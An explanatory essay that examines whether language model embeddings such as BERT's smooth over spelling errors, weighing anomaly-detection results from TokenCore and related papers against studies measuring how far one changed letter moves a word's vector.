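# Do language model embeddings smooth over spelling errors? Semantic similarity training and sensitivity to corrupted text

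## How text becomes vectors, and what smoothing would mean

A language model works on numbers, so text must first be converted into them. An embedding is a vector, an ordered list of a few hundred to a few thousand numbers, that represents a piece of text. Programs that search, sort or group documents compare embeddings instead of words, and treat two texts as close in meaning if their vectors are close together. Anomaly detectors, which look for abnormal text such as spam or corrupted messages, often use embeddings too.

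Much of the text that language models process contains spelling errors. Sperduti and Moreo (2026), in *Misspellings in natural language processing*, found no agreed definition of a misspelling in the field. The categories they collect include swapping two neighbouring letters ("nice" to "ncie"), scrambling the inner letters ("absolute" to "alusobte") and replacing one letter with another ("nice" to "nite"). Researchers disagree about how such errors affect embeddings. Some hold that they have almost no effect, because training makes language models sensitive to meaning rather than form. Others have measured cases where one wrong letter moves a word's embedding a long way.

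### Tokens

Most language models read text as tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words, rather than letter by letter. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, a model released by Google researchers in 2018 and used in many of the papers on this question, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Common words tend to have their own tokens, and the tokenizer splits other words into smaller pieces.

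A misspelling usually turns a word from the vocabulary into something the tokenizer has to assemble. Matthews, Starr and van Schijndel (2024), in *Semantics or spelling?*, changed the second "n" of "contenders" to an "l" and compared the splits in BERT and two other language models, GPT-2 and XLNet:

| Model | "contenders" | "contelders" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | contenders | cont + e + ld + ers |
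| BERT | contender + s | con + tel + ders |
| XLNet | contenders | con + tel + der + s |

The two spellings share nine of their ten letters, but they have no tokens in common in any of the three models. The network's inputs therefore overlap only in the surrounding sentence.

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) reports the size of this effect for five tokenizers. It counts the tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the clean sequence into the noisy one, then divides by the length of the clean sequence. At a noise level of 0.1, word noise (dropping or swapping whole words) gave 0.09 to 0.11, while character noise (changing letters) gave 0.66 to 0.86, six to ten times as much. Part of the gap arises because a word has several letters, and changing any one of them alters the word. If a level of 0.1 means one word in ten for word noise and one letter in ten for character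 noise, as the word figures suggest, then character noise alters about four in ten five-letter words. The rest of the gap presumably arises because one changed letter can split a word into several tokens.

According to *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026), deleting a letter tends to break a token, while changing case typically keeps the word in one piece. The widely used "uncased" version of BERT converts all its input to lower case, which removes any capitalisation errors before the network processes the text.

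### From tokens to embeddings

The model first looks up a fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary. The network's layers (twelve in the smaller BERT) then repeatedly update each token's vector with information from other tokens. The resulting contextual embedding has 768 numbers per token in the smaller BERT and varies with the sentence, so "bank" gets one vector beside "river" and another beside "loan". Older systems such as word2vec gave each word a single vector regardless of context. In BERT a token draws on the words to its left and right, but in the GPT models it draws only on the text before it, so nothing later in the sentence can help correct the vector of a misspelt word.

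Because words come apart into tokens, anyone who wants one vector per word has to combine several. Matthews and colleagues average them. Cao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Token-Level Text Anomaly Detection*, take the largest value in each dimension, hoping to keep the strongest sign of abnormality from any piece. (In their work, and in the detection papers that follow it, "token-level" means word-level, as Qian, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *DiFA*, state outright.)

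A sentence embedding needs one more step, which reduces the token vectors to a single vector. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) lists the usual options: average all the token vectors, take the vector of a special summary token, or, less often, take the maximum in each dimension. Averaging dilutes a single error, but a misspelled word can split into more tokens and so make up more of the average. In a sentence of twenty tokens, GPT-2 encodes "contenders" as one token and "contelders" as four, so the word's share of the average rises from 1/20 to 4/23. The error also changes the vectors of neighbouring tokens, because the model mixes information between tokens.

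Two measures of closeness are in common use. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the two points. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

and ignores their length. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way, so their cosine is 1, the highest possible, although they lie 5 units apart. If one first scales all vectors to length 1, the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 − 2cos(u,v), and the two measures rank pairs identically. Even without the scaling the choice often matters little: Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, tried both when comparing sentences and got roughly the same results.

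A cosine value means little without a baseline. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021) explain in *SimCSE* that the embeddings of ordinary pretrained language models occupy a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts can have a high cosine. A value of 0.9 between a sentence and its misspelt copy would indicate a small change if unrelated sentences had a cosine of 0.2, but a large one if they had a cosine of 0.85.

### What the training tasks reward

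The numbers in an embedding result from training, and whether they should keep a trace of a spelling error depends on the task.

Masked language modelling trains a model to fill gaps in text. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a blank marker, and trained the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. They replaced a tenth of the chosen tokens with random ones instead, and BERT still had to predict the originals. The task therefore rewards vectors from which the fitting word can be recovered even when a wrong one is in its place.

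Training a model to predict the next token, as with the GPT models, rewards it for using anything in the preceding text that helps. A typo can help, since text with one typo is more likely to contain another.

In replaced-token detection, a small helper model replaces some tokens, and the main model predicts whether each token is original. *ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task as an alternative to masking that takes less compute. The task rewards vectors that preserve signs that a token doesn't fit its context. But the helper model chooses substitutes that are likely in that context, so they are quite unlike random letter errors.

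Similarity training usually starts from a pretrained model. It pulls together the vectors of texts that match in meaning and pushes others apart, typically with a contrastive loss, a formula that penalises the model when a text lies nearer to non-matching texts than to its match. In one version of SimCSE, the matching texts are pairs written by people, where one sentence follows from the other. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the standard last stage for today's embedding models, in which a pretrained network's token vectors are pooled into one and the network is trained on text pairs.

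Devlin and colleagues trained BERT to predict masked words and to decide whether one passage followed another in the source text. They did not train it on similarity, and they noted in a footnote that its summary vector is not a meaningful sentence representation without further training. Reimers and Gurevych compared the cosines between sentence vectors with human similarity ratings over seven test sets. Averaged BERT vectors reached a rank correlation of 54.8, where 100 is perfect agreement, below the 61.3 they got by averaging older, static word vectors. After training on sentence pairs labelled as agreeing, contradictory or neutral, the same network reached 74.9.

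Cao and colleagues ran their detection experiments on plain BERT and explain the smoothing they report by saying that such models are trained on similarity, but plain BERT is not trained that way. It could still smooth over spelling errors for another reason, perhaps because masked language modelling rewards recovering the word that fits.

### Detectors that learn from normal text only

Evidence for smoothing comes mostly from one-class detection, in which the detector trains only on normal text. Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *SIM*, contrast this with spell checking and grammatical error detection, where the training data contains labelled mistakes of a known type. TokenCore, the detector of Cao and colleagues, is a simple example of one-class detection. It stores the vector of every word in a set of normal documents, then gives each word in a new document an anomaly score equal to the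 distance from its vector to the nearest stored one. Because the training data contains no errors, such a detector can measure how far a vector is from the stored ones but can't learn whether a misspelling or an unusual topic caused the difference.

Researchers grade these detectors with two numbers, AUROC and AUPRC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous word scores above a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of flagged words that are anomalous) against recall (the share of anomalous words that are flagged) as the threshold for a flag drops. Chance level for AUPRC is the share of anomalous words in the data.

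When anomalies are rare, AUROC and AUPRC can give very different impressions. If 100 of 10,000 words are misspelt, a crude detector that flags 80 of them and a tenth of the 9,900 normal words has an AUROC of 0.85 (counting ties as half), which sounds good. But 990 of its 1,070 flags are false alarms, so only 7.5% are right, and its AUPRC is about 0.06. Random flagging would get an AUROC of 0.5 and an AUPRC of 0.01.

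Cao and colleagues report that anomalous words may be under 1% of the total even in anomalous documents, and their results also show a much higher AUROC than AUPRC. On text messages injected with gibberish, TokenCore reached an AUROC of 0.679 and an AUPRC of 0.014. They do not give the share of gibberish words, but another detector they tested had an AUROC of 0.53, which is close to chance, and an AUPRC of 0.0098. Chance level for AUPRC on that data is therefore probably a little under 0.01, which makes TokenCore's 0.014 a modest improvement over chance.

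### Displacement and separability

Displacement is the distance between the vectors of a clean text and its corrupted version. Separability is how well one can tell corrupted words from normal words by their vectors, without clean versions to compare against.

A misspelling can move a word's vector a long way and still be hard to detect. Suppose the wrong letter moves "contelders" far from "contenders" and places it among rare surnames and foreign words. Because its new neighbours are all normal text, a detector like TokenCore would give it a low anomaly score. Small shifts can also be easy to detect if every misspelling moves its word by the same amount in the same few dimensions, because a detector that looked at those dimensions could find nearly every error. A detector that added up distance over all 768 dimensions would probably miss them, which is roughly what Yan and colleagues think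 happens with subtle anomalies.

"Smoothing" can mean either small displacement or poor separability. In the first sense, an erroneous word gets nearly the same vector as its correct spelling. In the second, its vector is close to those of ordinary words in general, though the error may have changed it a great deal. Cao and colleagues formally define a word as anomalous only if its embedding deviates significantly from those of normal words, so under a strict reading a perfectly smoothed misspelling would not be an anomaly. Their experiments avoid this problem because the labels come from people or from the injection of gibberish and do not depend on the vectors.

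Researchers disagree about whether surface errors vanish from the vectors or distort them. Cao and colleagues infer smoothing because detectors scored poorly without a clean copy to consult, which is evidence about how separable clean and corrupted text are. Matthews and colleagues compare each word with its one-letter variant and infer distortion from how far the vector moves. Both results can hold for the same model.

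## The case that embeddings smooth over surface errors

The smoothing claim in its current form goes back to the January 2026 paper in which Cao and colleagues introduced TokenCore. Their wording becomes more confident over the course of the paper. In the introduction they write that language models are "potentially smoothing out surface-level anomalies such as spelling errors". In the results section they write that the embeddings "tend to smooth out" gibberish and grammatical errors because the models prioritize content over form, and they later list this as one of their observations. Two September 2026 papers repeat the claim. Yan and colleagues write that pretrained models "inevitably smooth out surface anomalies", while Qian and colleagues mostly use "may".

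The three papers offer less support than three independent studies would. The two September papers share three authors, all three papers use the same BERT model and the same three datasets, and Qian and colleagues reprint the TokenCore paper's scores for the older detectors. Yan and colleagues reran those detectors, so the papers amount to one body of evidence and one partial replication.

The strongest argument that embeddings smooth over surface errors is that context reveals the intended word. Someone who reads "I recieved your parcel" understands it at once because the other words leave little doubt about the verb. A model that has learned to use context well should do the same, and the better it gets, the closer its vector for "recieved" should be to its vector for "received". A detector that looks for unusual vectors then has nothing to find. Context doesn't correct an odd meaning in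 the same way. "Tasteless" among a thousand positive restaurant reviews is an ordinary, correctly spelled word, but its meaning sets it apart. A detector that uses vectors from a single model should therefore find odd meanings more easily than odd forms, and Cao and colleagues report that TokenCore does.

### How TokenCore scores a word

TokenCore adapts PatchCore, a method for finding anomalies in images, to text. No network needs further training.

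Where the tokenizer has split a word into $n$ pieces, TokenCore merges their BERT vectors by taking the largest value in each dimension:

$$e_{\text{word}}=\max(e_1,e_2,\dots,e_n).$$

If two pieces had the vectors (0.2, −1.0, 0.5) and (0.9, −0.3, −0.4), the word would get (0.9, −0.3, 0.5), which matches neither.

The merged vectors of all words in the normal training documents go into a memory bank $M$. Because the vectors depend on context, every occurrence of a word gets its own entry, so "is" may appear in the bank hundreds of times. To score a new word, the program finds the nearest entry:

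$$s_{\text{word}}=\min_{m\in M} d(e_{\text{word}},m),$$

where $d$ is a distance, for example the Euclidean one.

A document's score is the average of its word scores, which works badly when only one word is wrong. Suppose nineteen words of a message score 5 and one gibberish string scores 15. The message averages 5.5, so it ranks as less suspicious than a harmless message on an unusual topic whose words all score 5.6. Cao and colleagues list this dilution among the unsolved problems.

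They compared TokenCore with six older detectors, all working on the same merged BERT vectors. The two most relevant here are LUNAR and ECOD. LUNAR feeds distances to nearest neighbours into a small neural network, so it resembles TokenCore. ECOD measures how far into the tail of the normal values each number falls, separately for each of the 768 dimensions, and combines the results.

### Three datasets and their scores

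The surface errors come from two datasets. The first contains 4,518 text messages from a collection that Li, Li and colleagues (2025) prepared for *NLP-ADBench*, a benchmark of text anomaly detection. Cao and colleagues inserted meaningless strings such as "jasdhnjsdb" into randomly chosen normal messages to create 393 anomalous ones (8.7%). The second contains 300 sentences from a public collection of grammar corrections, 270 correct and 30 with errors.

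For odd meanings, they used 1,100 Google Maps reviews of one restaurant in the United States. Fifty are negative, and the authors marked by hand the words that express criticism or complaint.

In every case half of the normal documents filled the memory bank, and the other half joined the anomalous documents in the test set. Cao and colleagues report these word-level scores, with AUROC first and AUPRC in brackets:

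| Detector | Gibberish in messages | Negative words in reviews | Grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenCore | 0.68 (0.014) | 0.83 (0.053) | 0.64 (0.041) |
| LUNAR | 0.67 (0.014) | 0.83 (0.052) | 0.61 (0.038) |
| ECOD | 0.82 (0.029) | 0.70 (0.087) | 0.45 (0.027) |
| Isolation Forest | 0.82 (0.034) | 0.71 (0.077) | 0.50 (0.030) |
| Autoencoder | 0.39 (0.007) | 0.67 (0.021) | 0.62 (0.039) |

(Isolation Forest cuts the data at random and counts how few cuts it takes to separate a point from the rest. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress and rebuild normal vectors, and its error on a new vector serves as the anomaly score.)

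TokenCore's row fits the prediction. With the same encoder and detector, negative words stand out much more than surface errors. The document scores show the same pattern, with an AUROC of 0.96 for negative reviews, 0.66 for ungrammatical sentences and 0.59 for messages with gibberish. TokenCore's document AUPRC is 0.75 on reviews, more than eight times the chance level of about 0.09 implied by the size of the test set. It is only a little better than chance on the two kinds of surface error, at 0.26 against about 0.18 for ungrammatical sentences and 0.21 against about 0.16 for gibberish.

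The AUPRC values for single words are very low throughout. AUPRC is roughly the average precision over all thresholds, so a value of 0.014 means that about one flagged word in 70 was really gibberish, and 0.053 means that about one in 19 was really a complaint. The values are low partly because the marked words are rare. On grammar, Isolation Forest had an AUROC of exactly chance and an AUPRC of 0.030, so the chance level for AUPRC must be close to 0.030, and TokenCore's 0.041 is only slightly above it. On reviews, the autoencoder had an AUPRC of 0.021 with an AUROC clearly above chance, so the chance level for AUPRC is probably lower still, and TokenCore's 0.053 beats it by a wider margin. The three tasks keep the same ranking, but even on the "easy" one a user would get mostly false alarms. ECOD has a worse AUROC than TokenCore on reviews but a better AUPRC.

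### Does the pattern come from BERT or from the detector?

Cao and colleagues attribute the pattern to the way BERT represents text, but the pattern depends on the detector. ECOD and Isolation Forest detected gibberish better than negative reviews (0.82 against about 0.70), as did Deep SVDD, which learns a compact region around normal data. When Yan and colleagues repeated the experiment over three random seeds, ECOD (0.83 against 0.69) and Isolation Forest (0.76 against 0.68) still did better on gibberish, but Deep SVDD did not. TokenCore's scores also held up, at 0.70, 0.82 and 0.64.

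All the detectors work on the same vectors, so if BERT had given "jasdhnjsdb" practically the vector of a normal word, no detector could have reached 0.82 from it. Both September papers get above 0.98 on gibberish with detectors that take only BERT vectors as input. So BERT doesn't smooth over gibberish in the strict sense. The nearest-neighbour distance doesn't pick up the difference, but that is a weaker finding and partly one about TokenCore.

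Cao and colleagues see the conflict and recommend statistical detectors for corrupted characters and memory banks for odd meanings. That advice is sensible but hard to reconcile with their diagnosis, because changing the detector can't help if the encoder has already removed the error.

One possible reason a nearest-neighbour detector would miss a string as strange as "jasdhnjsdb" is the content of its memory bank. Normal text messages are full of abbreviations, slang and stretched words, so the bank probably holds many vectors of odd strings, and gibberish could have close neighbours among them. The same detector might do far better with a bank of edited prose.

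The merging step confounds the result in the other direction. Taking the largest value per dimension can only push numbers up, and it pushes them further when a word has more pieces. If the pieces' values in a dimension were independent draws from a bell curve, the largest of five would lie on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. A ten-letter jumble probably breaks into several pieces, so many of its 768 numbers would land in the upper tail, and ECOD gives higher scores to values in the tails. Some of that 0.82 may therefore reflect the number of word pieces rather than how BERT's layers process gibberish. Nobody has tested this, though averaging the pieces instead of taking the maximum would be an easy check.

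One result in the table supports the smoothing claim more than the paper's discussion suggests. The autoencoder's AUROC on gibberish is 0.39, and Yan and colleagues got 0.37. Both are well below chance, which means the network rebuilt gibberish more accurately than normal words. That could happen if BERT gives a meaningless string a vector that resembles an average of its surroundings. This reading is speculative, and a different kind of autoencoder in the paper by Qian and colleagues separates the same gibberish from normal words almost perfectly.

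### Gibberish and wrong verbs are not misspellings

Cao and colleagues give spelling errors as their example when they introduce the claim, but none of their datasets consists of ordinary misspellings. The inserted strings, such as "jasdhnjsdb", have no correct version, so BERT can't move them towards an intended word, as the argument about "recieved" requires. It could only use the context to guess a word that would fit the position.

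Most of the grammar errors are different, since each word can be correct by itself. Yan and colleagues give the example that BERT's vectors for "am" and "is" are highly similar, while those for "good" and "stupid" are less so. They infer from this that "is" in place of "am" would be hard to tell from normal text.

The illustration compares two correct words. "Am" and "is" are forms of one verb and do the same job in a sentence, so almost any useful embedding would put them near each other. Their similarity therefore doesn't show whether BERT's embeddings reflect the error in "I is tired." TokenCore could also miss this error for a simpler reason. Its memory bank contains "is" from hundreds of normal sentences, and the wrong "is" may lie close to those entries because it's the same word. In that case the detector would fail because BERT had preserved the written form. The same mechanism can't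 hide a misspelling like "contelders," because the memory bank is built from normal text and has no entries for it.

The grammar result also rests on few wrong words, because the test has only thirty faulty sentences. If each contains one wrong word, the usual formula for the standard error of an AUROC gives about 0.055, so the 95% confidence interval around TokenCore's 0.64 runs from about 0.53 to 0.75. That interval only just excludes chance, and it is too wide to show that grammar errors are harder to detect than gibberish.

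Detectors that don't use BERT's pretrained vectors struggle with grammar too. Bejan, Manolache and Popescu (2023), in *AD-NLP*, tested four one-class detectors on sentences from linguistics publications, each labelled as acceptable or unacceptable English. Three used static word vectors or similar pretrained word embeddings and had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.53. The fourth, DATE, trains a network of BERT's type from scratch, partly on replaced-token detection, and reached 0.57. These sentences are hard (one unacceptable example is "They caused him to become angry by making him"), and the detectors scored whole sentences. Still, if a network with DATE's training barely beats chance, a low score on grammar is poor evidence that BERT's particular training hid the errors. Learning only from correct sentences may be a bad way to find grammatical mistakes.

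The high score comes from the reviews, where Cao and colleagues counted a positive review as normal only if it had no grammatical errors but set no such condition for negative ones. Surface errors may therefore be more common among the anomalies than in the memory bank. In a negative review shown by Qian and colleagues, their detector gives a high anomaly score to "Tastless", which is both a complaint and a misspelling. How often this happens is unclear, but with only 50 negative reviews, a few such words could shift the result.

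Finally, the explanation attributes the weak scores to training for meaning, but all three papers use only one encoder, uncased BERT. To test the explanation, one would keep the data and the detector fixed and swap in an encoder trained on a different task. If surface errors then stood out and negative words did not, the explanation would be much stronger. Without that comparison, the low scores could equally come from the data, the merging of word pieces or the distance measure.

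### An earlier benchmark with the opposite ranking

A year before TokenCore, several of the same researchers reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested combinations of eight embedding models and eight detectors on two datasets each of spam, fake news and offensive language. Each text was represented by a single vector, and anomalous texts were removed until they made up roughly 3 to 4% of the texts.

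Spam was the easiest to detect. Many combinations of model and detector reached an AUROC above 0.8, and several passed 0.95 on email. Offensive tweets and hate speech rarely scored above 0.6 with any combination. Fake news fell in between, with scores around or above 0.8 for posts about COVID and much less consistent scores for politicians' statements. The paper attributes the success on spam to visible marks such as web addresses, nonsense text and repetition, which it suggests embeddings represent well. One of its examples is an email that offers "oxyccontttin" with "no script needeeed". It suggests that offensive language is harder to detect because it depends on context.

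TAD-Bench (January 2025) reported that embeddings captured surface patterns well and had trouble with meaning in context, while TokenCore (January 2026) reported that they captured meaning and smoothed out the surface. TokenCore does not discuss the difference, much of which probably comes from the unit of analysis. A spam email is abnormal throughout, while a text message with one inserted string is normal except for that string. Spam also has unusual content, so a model that corrected every "needeeed" would still place an advertisement for painkillers far from office correspondence. Good scores on spam therefore don't prove that the embeddings preserved the misspellings. But TAD-Bench does undermine the general rule that embeddings pick up odd meanings and miss odd forms, because the embeddings hardly separated hate speech from other tweets, even though hate speech is as clear a case of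 abnormal meaning as a bad restaurant review.

TAD-Bench also comes closest to the missing comparison between encoders. After tuning, a nearest-neighbour detector on email spam had an AUROC of 0.77 with BERT, 0.93 with Llama (a model trained to predict the next token), 0.96 with OpenAI's smaller embedding model and 0.97 with MiniLM, a small network with similarity training. In two-dimensional plots of the vectors, spam and normal messages also overlap more with BERT than with most of the other models. In *NLP-ADBench*, Li and colleagues likewise found that OpenAI's embeddings beat BERT's over eight datasets. If similarity training hid abnormal text, we would expect MiniLM to do worse than plain BERT, but on email it did much better.

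On text-message spam the order reverses, with BERT scoring 0.57 and MiniLM 0.35. This is probably an artefact of nearest-neighbour detection. Cao and colleagues note in *TAD-Bench* that spam texts resemble each other, and they did not restrict the training data to normal messages, so a spam message with near copies in the data has close neighbours and looks normal. With INNE, a detector that isolates points by drawing spheres around them, BERT and MiniLM tied at 0.65 and OpenAI's older embedding model reached 0.89. These results don't isolate the effect of spelling, but they show that BERT is a poor stand-in for embeddings in general.

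### What the authors could reply

TokenCore has a decent answer to the complaint about misspellings. Gibberish should be easier to detect, because "Jasdhnjsdb" resembles no word and fits no sentence, while "recieved" is one letter swap away from a word that fits. If a distance-based detector scores only 0.68 on gibberish, it should do worse on misspellings. But this assumes that TokenCore misses gibberish because of how BERT treats it. If the cause is the untidy memory bank, the result doesn't carry over to typos in clean text.

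They could also say that ECOD's 0.82 looks better than it is. Its AUPRC of 0.029 means about one correct flag in 34, and on grammar its score fell to 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. The claim was about a tendency, and someone running a detector cares whether errors show up in its scores, even if a better method might find traces of them in the vectors. I think this reply works for the claim that embeddings "tend to" smooth over errors but fails for the claim that they "inevitably" do.

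Grammar errors remain the best evidence that embeddings smooth over surface errors. TokenCore isn't the only detector that is weak on them. The part of Qian and colleagues' system that takes only BERT vectors scored 0.99 on gibberish but 0.57 on grammar. An ordinary misspelling resembles gibberish because normal text doesn't contain it, but it also resembles a grammar error because the rest of the sentence suggests the right word. It's hard to guess which of the two scores a misspelling would be closer to, and the three datasets don't show it.

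## The case that one wrong letter moves an embedding too far

Matthews and colleagues tested ordinary misspellings, which none of the detection experiments used. They changed one letter in each of 68,725 words and measured how far the word's vector moved. In most of the models they tested, the misspelled word did not get nearly the same vector as the original. If context reveals the intended word, as the smoothing argument holds, then "enmugh" in "It is close enmugh to the Earth" should get nearly the same vector as "enough". Many researchers also treat the similarity of two contextual embeddings as the similarity of two meanings, for example when they track how a word's sense changes over time, and on that view too a typo should hardly matter.

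Earlier studies had found that misspellings make models perform worse. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) cites Belinkov and Bisk, who in 2018 reported significant losses in translation quality after corrupting only a small fraction of the input. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues called noisy text the Achilles' heel of BERT. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) credits them with finding that natural misspellings can significantly degrade language models. But these studies measured performance on complete tasks, and a bad translation doesn't show whether the embeddings caused the error.

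### One letter in 68,725 words

Matthews and colleagues took every distinct alphabetic word of more than three letters from a standard collection of Wikipedia text. In each word, they replaced one randomly chosen letter with another random letter of the same case, changing "particles" to "partfcles", for example. They then ran both spellings through eleven models from five families: BERT, RoBERTa (a later model with BERT's design), XLNet, GPT-2 and BLOOM. The models ranged from 109 million to 1.6 billion parameters.

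Each pair was tested twice, first with the words alone and then with each word in the same 100-word Wikipedia passage, where the two inputs differed by one character in several hundred. Each word's vector was the average of its token vectors from the last layer.

Matthews and colleagues compared the vectors by cosine and also by Spearman's rank correlation, because a few dimensions with very large values can dominate a cosine. The rank correlation replaces the numbers in each vector by their ranks, from smallest to largest, and compares those. With $n$ dimensions and a difference $d_i$ between the two ranks in dimension $i$, and no ties, it is

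$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The vectors (100, 1, 2, 3) and (100, 3, 2, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9996 because the shared 100 dominates the other components. Their ranks differ by 0, 2, 0 and 2, so Spearman's $\rho = 1 - 48/60 = 0.2$.

The real models showed a similar pattern. For words without context, BLOOM, the smallest GPT-2 and both RoBERTa models had average cosines close to 1 however many tokens the word had, so by cosine they looked almost unaffected by typos. But rank correlations were low in every model. They were between 0.2 and 0.5 for words that were a single token before the edit, and high only for words with the most tokens.

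Adding 100 words of context helped some models much more than others. Similarity rose notably in BERT and XLNet but hardly at all in BLOOM, RoBERTa and the larger GPT-2 models. Single-token words still averaged a rank correlation of about 0.5. On their poster, Matthews and colleagues write that context does not significantly reduce the effect "for any model", which is stronger than what the paper reports. The difference matters because BERT, the encoder used in all the smoothing papers, is one of the two families that context helped notably, although those papers used the uncased version and Matthews and colleagues used the cased one. It is unclear why RoBERTa gained so little, since, like BERT, it learns by masked language modelling and reads the words on both sides.

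The words affected most are also the common kind. More than a third of the English words in the test were single tokens, and up to 90% of all alphabetic words had fewer than three. After the edit, most had three or more. Matthews and colleagues conclude that changing one character makes a word lose 40% to 60% of its "semantic identity", even with 100 words of context.

### From "particles" to "partfcles"

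One would expect a large shift from the way the models take in text. "Particles" is usually a single token, whereas the tokenizer has to split "partfcles" into pieces, perhaps "part", "fc" and "les". The model looks up each token's vector by an index number, and nothing in the number for "particles" indicates that the word starts with "part", so the eight letters the two spellings share don't help the model match them at this stage.

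The model learned the vectors for these pieces from other text, where "part" mostly occurred in phrases like "part of" and "fc" in the names of football clubs. Neither starting vector has much to do with physics, so any resemblance to "particles" has to come from the later layers.

This also explains why typos do the most damage to words with few tokens. Hofmann and colleagues (2021) distinguished between word meanings stored in a single token's vector and those the model has to compute from several tokens. When a typo breaks up a single-token word, the model can no longer use the stored meaning and has to compute one from unrelated fragments.

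Long, rare words lose less similarity, partly because a typo leaves most of their tokens unchanged. Suppose a surname takes six tokens and a typo breaks one of them in two. Five of the resulting seven tokens are the same as before, so the average of their vectors probably moves only a little. Matthews and colleagues take the near-perfect similarity of such words as a sign that models can in principle use context to make up for a typo. But these words also scored high without any context, and the shared tokens are enough to explain the high scores.

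### Which pieces survive

Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Can Pretrained Language Models Derive Correct Semantics from Corrupt Subwords under Noise?*, classified typos by how they change a word's tokens. They compared the sets of tokens in the clean and misspelled versions to find which tokens the two shared, which the typo removed and which it added. The damage is complete if the two versions share no tokens, and they treat the loss of a single whole-word token as a special case of this. The damage is partial if some tokens survive and others are replaced. A typo may also keep every original token and only add new ones.

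They tested adjectives from a list of positive and negative words. They made two kinds of typo, hitting a neighbouring key and swapping two letters, with one edit per word and the first and last letters unchanged. They also collected stretched spellings such as "amazinggg" from 1.6 million tweets. For each pair of clean and altered spellings, they measured the cosine between the two vectors and, as a baseline, the cosine between the clean word and the word "the".

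They then checked meaning in a second way, using classifiers fine-tuned to tell positive from negative film reviews. They kept only the words that the classifiers labelled correctly when spelt correctly, and counted how often the label was still right when the words were misspelt. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Damage | Example | Cosine: BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT | Accuracy: BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT |
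|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-word token lost | tasty → ta + aa + sty | 0.34, 0.55, 0.40 | 0.59, 0.60, 0.59 |
| All of several tokens lost | s + tun → stu + nn | 0.41, 0.65, 0.47 | 0.66, 0.57, 0.61 |
| Some tokens kept | effect + iveness → efe + ect + iveness | 0.58, 0.75, 0.61 | 0.79, 0.74, 0.75 |
| Tokens only added | hil + ario + us → hil + ario + us + s + s | 0.69, 0.85, 0.74 | 0.91, 0.95, 0.93 |
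| Baseline: "the" | | 0.69, 0.72, 0.68 | |

(The examples illustrate the categories. The first three rows of figures are for typos and the fourth is for stretched words, because a typo in the middle of a word never only adds tokens. ALBERT is a smaller relative of BERT.)

In all three models, when a typo replaced every token in a word, the misspelled word was less similar to its correct spelling than "the" was. Such typos are common. In BERT, 36% of typos removed the single token that stood for the whole word, and another 14% replaced every token of a word split into several, so half of them left none of the original tokens. In RoBERTa, the share was 58%.

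Partial damage did less harm when the surviving piece kept most of the word's meaning, as "upset" does in "upsetting". Extra tokens did more harm in the middle of a word than at the end. BERT's accuracy on stretched words was 0.74 with extra tokens in the middle and 0.91 with them at the end. The number of extra tokens also mattered. In 17 of 23 groups of stretched spellings that differed only in how often the same extra token occurred, ranking the spellings by number of extra tokens gave exactly the same order as ranking them by similarity.

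That last result weakens the comparison with "the". The clean adjective in the first row and "the" are both single tokens, while the misspelling's embedding is an average over several. If token count alone affects the cosine, some of the gap is unrelated to meaning. A fairer baseline would be an unrelated word that also takes three or four tokens.

The accuracy figures don't have this problem, and they confirm that the models fail to recognize the word. Accuracy was about 0.6, not much better than guessing. But a vector that moves further doesn't always lose more of the word's meaning, or at least of its sentiment. RoBERTa's cosine was lowest for typos that destroyed a whole-word token, yet its accuracy on them was slightly higher than for words that lost several tokens.

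All of this concerns isolated words, with no context to reveal the intended word. Li, Liu and Gao also tested whole sentences. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.66 with neighbouring-key typos and to 0.71 with swapped letters. On sorting news stories by topic, it fell only from 0.95 to 0.88 and 0.89 respectively. A review often depends on one or two words, whereas a news story has many words that indicate its topic. If their printed example is typical, the noise was heavy, since six of its twenty words are misspelt, including "directlr" and "deubt".

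### Are random letters a fair test?

Human misspellings follow patterns, and the same ones recur in the text that models train on, so common misspellings should move a vector less than random letters do. A random change might turn "enough" into "enmugh", which is not a common slip because "m" and "o" are not neighbours on the keyboard. A tokenizer built from web pages may even have a token for "teh", in which case the model could learn that token's vector from the same kinds of sentence as "the". Matthews and colleagues acknowledge that their noise may not match what people produce, and say they wanted a general picture of the models' behaviour instead of a study of particular errors.

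Random replacement also turns some real words into others, such as "band" into "bank", and then the vector should move. They don't discuss this drawback or describe a step that removes such pairs. Such edits should be most common in short words, which are usually single tokens, so they may exaggerate the damage to single-token words, the group that did worst. Replacing one letter also changes a quarter of a four-letter word.

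Much of the effect would probably remain with realistic errors, judging by Li, Liu and Gao, whose milder typos still left none of the original tokens intact half the time. But their typos were also artificial, and neither study compares common misspellings with rare ones.

The measures are harder to defend. Rank correlation keeps a few dimensions from dominating by weighting all of them equally, including any that are mostly noise. In the example with the two short vectors, 0.2 is the better description if the three small numbers encode the word's meaning, but 0.9996 is better if they are noise. A vector of 768 numbers could easily have many dimensions of both kinds.

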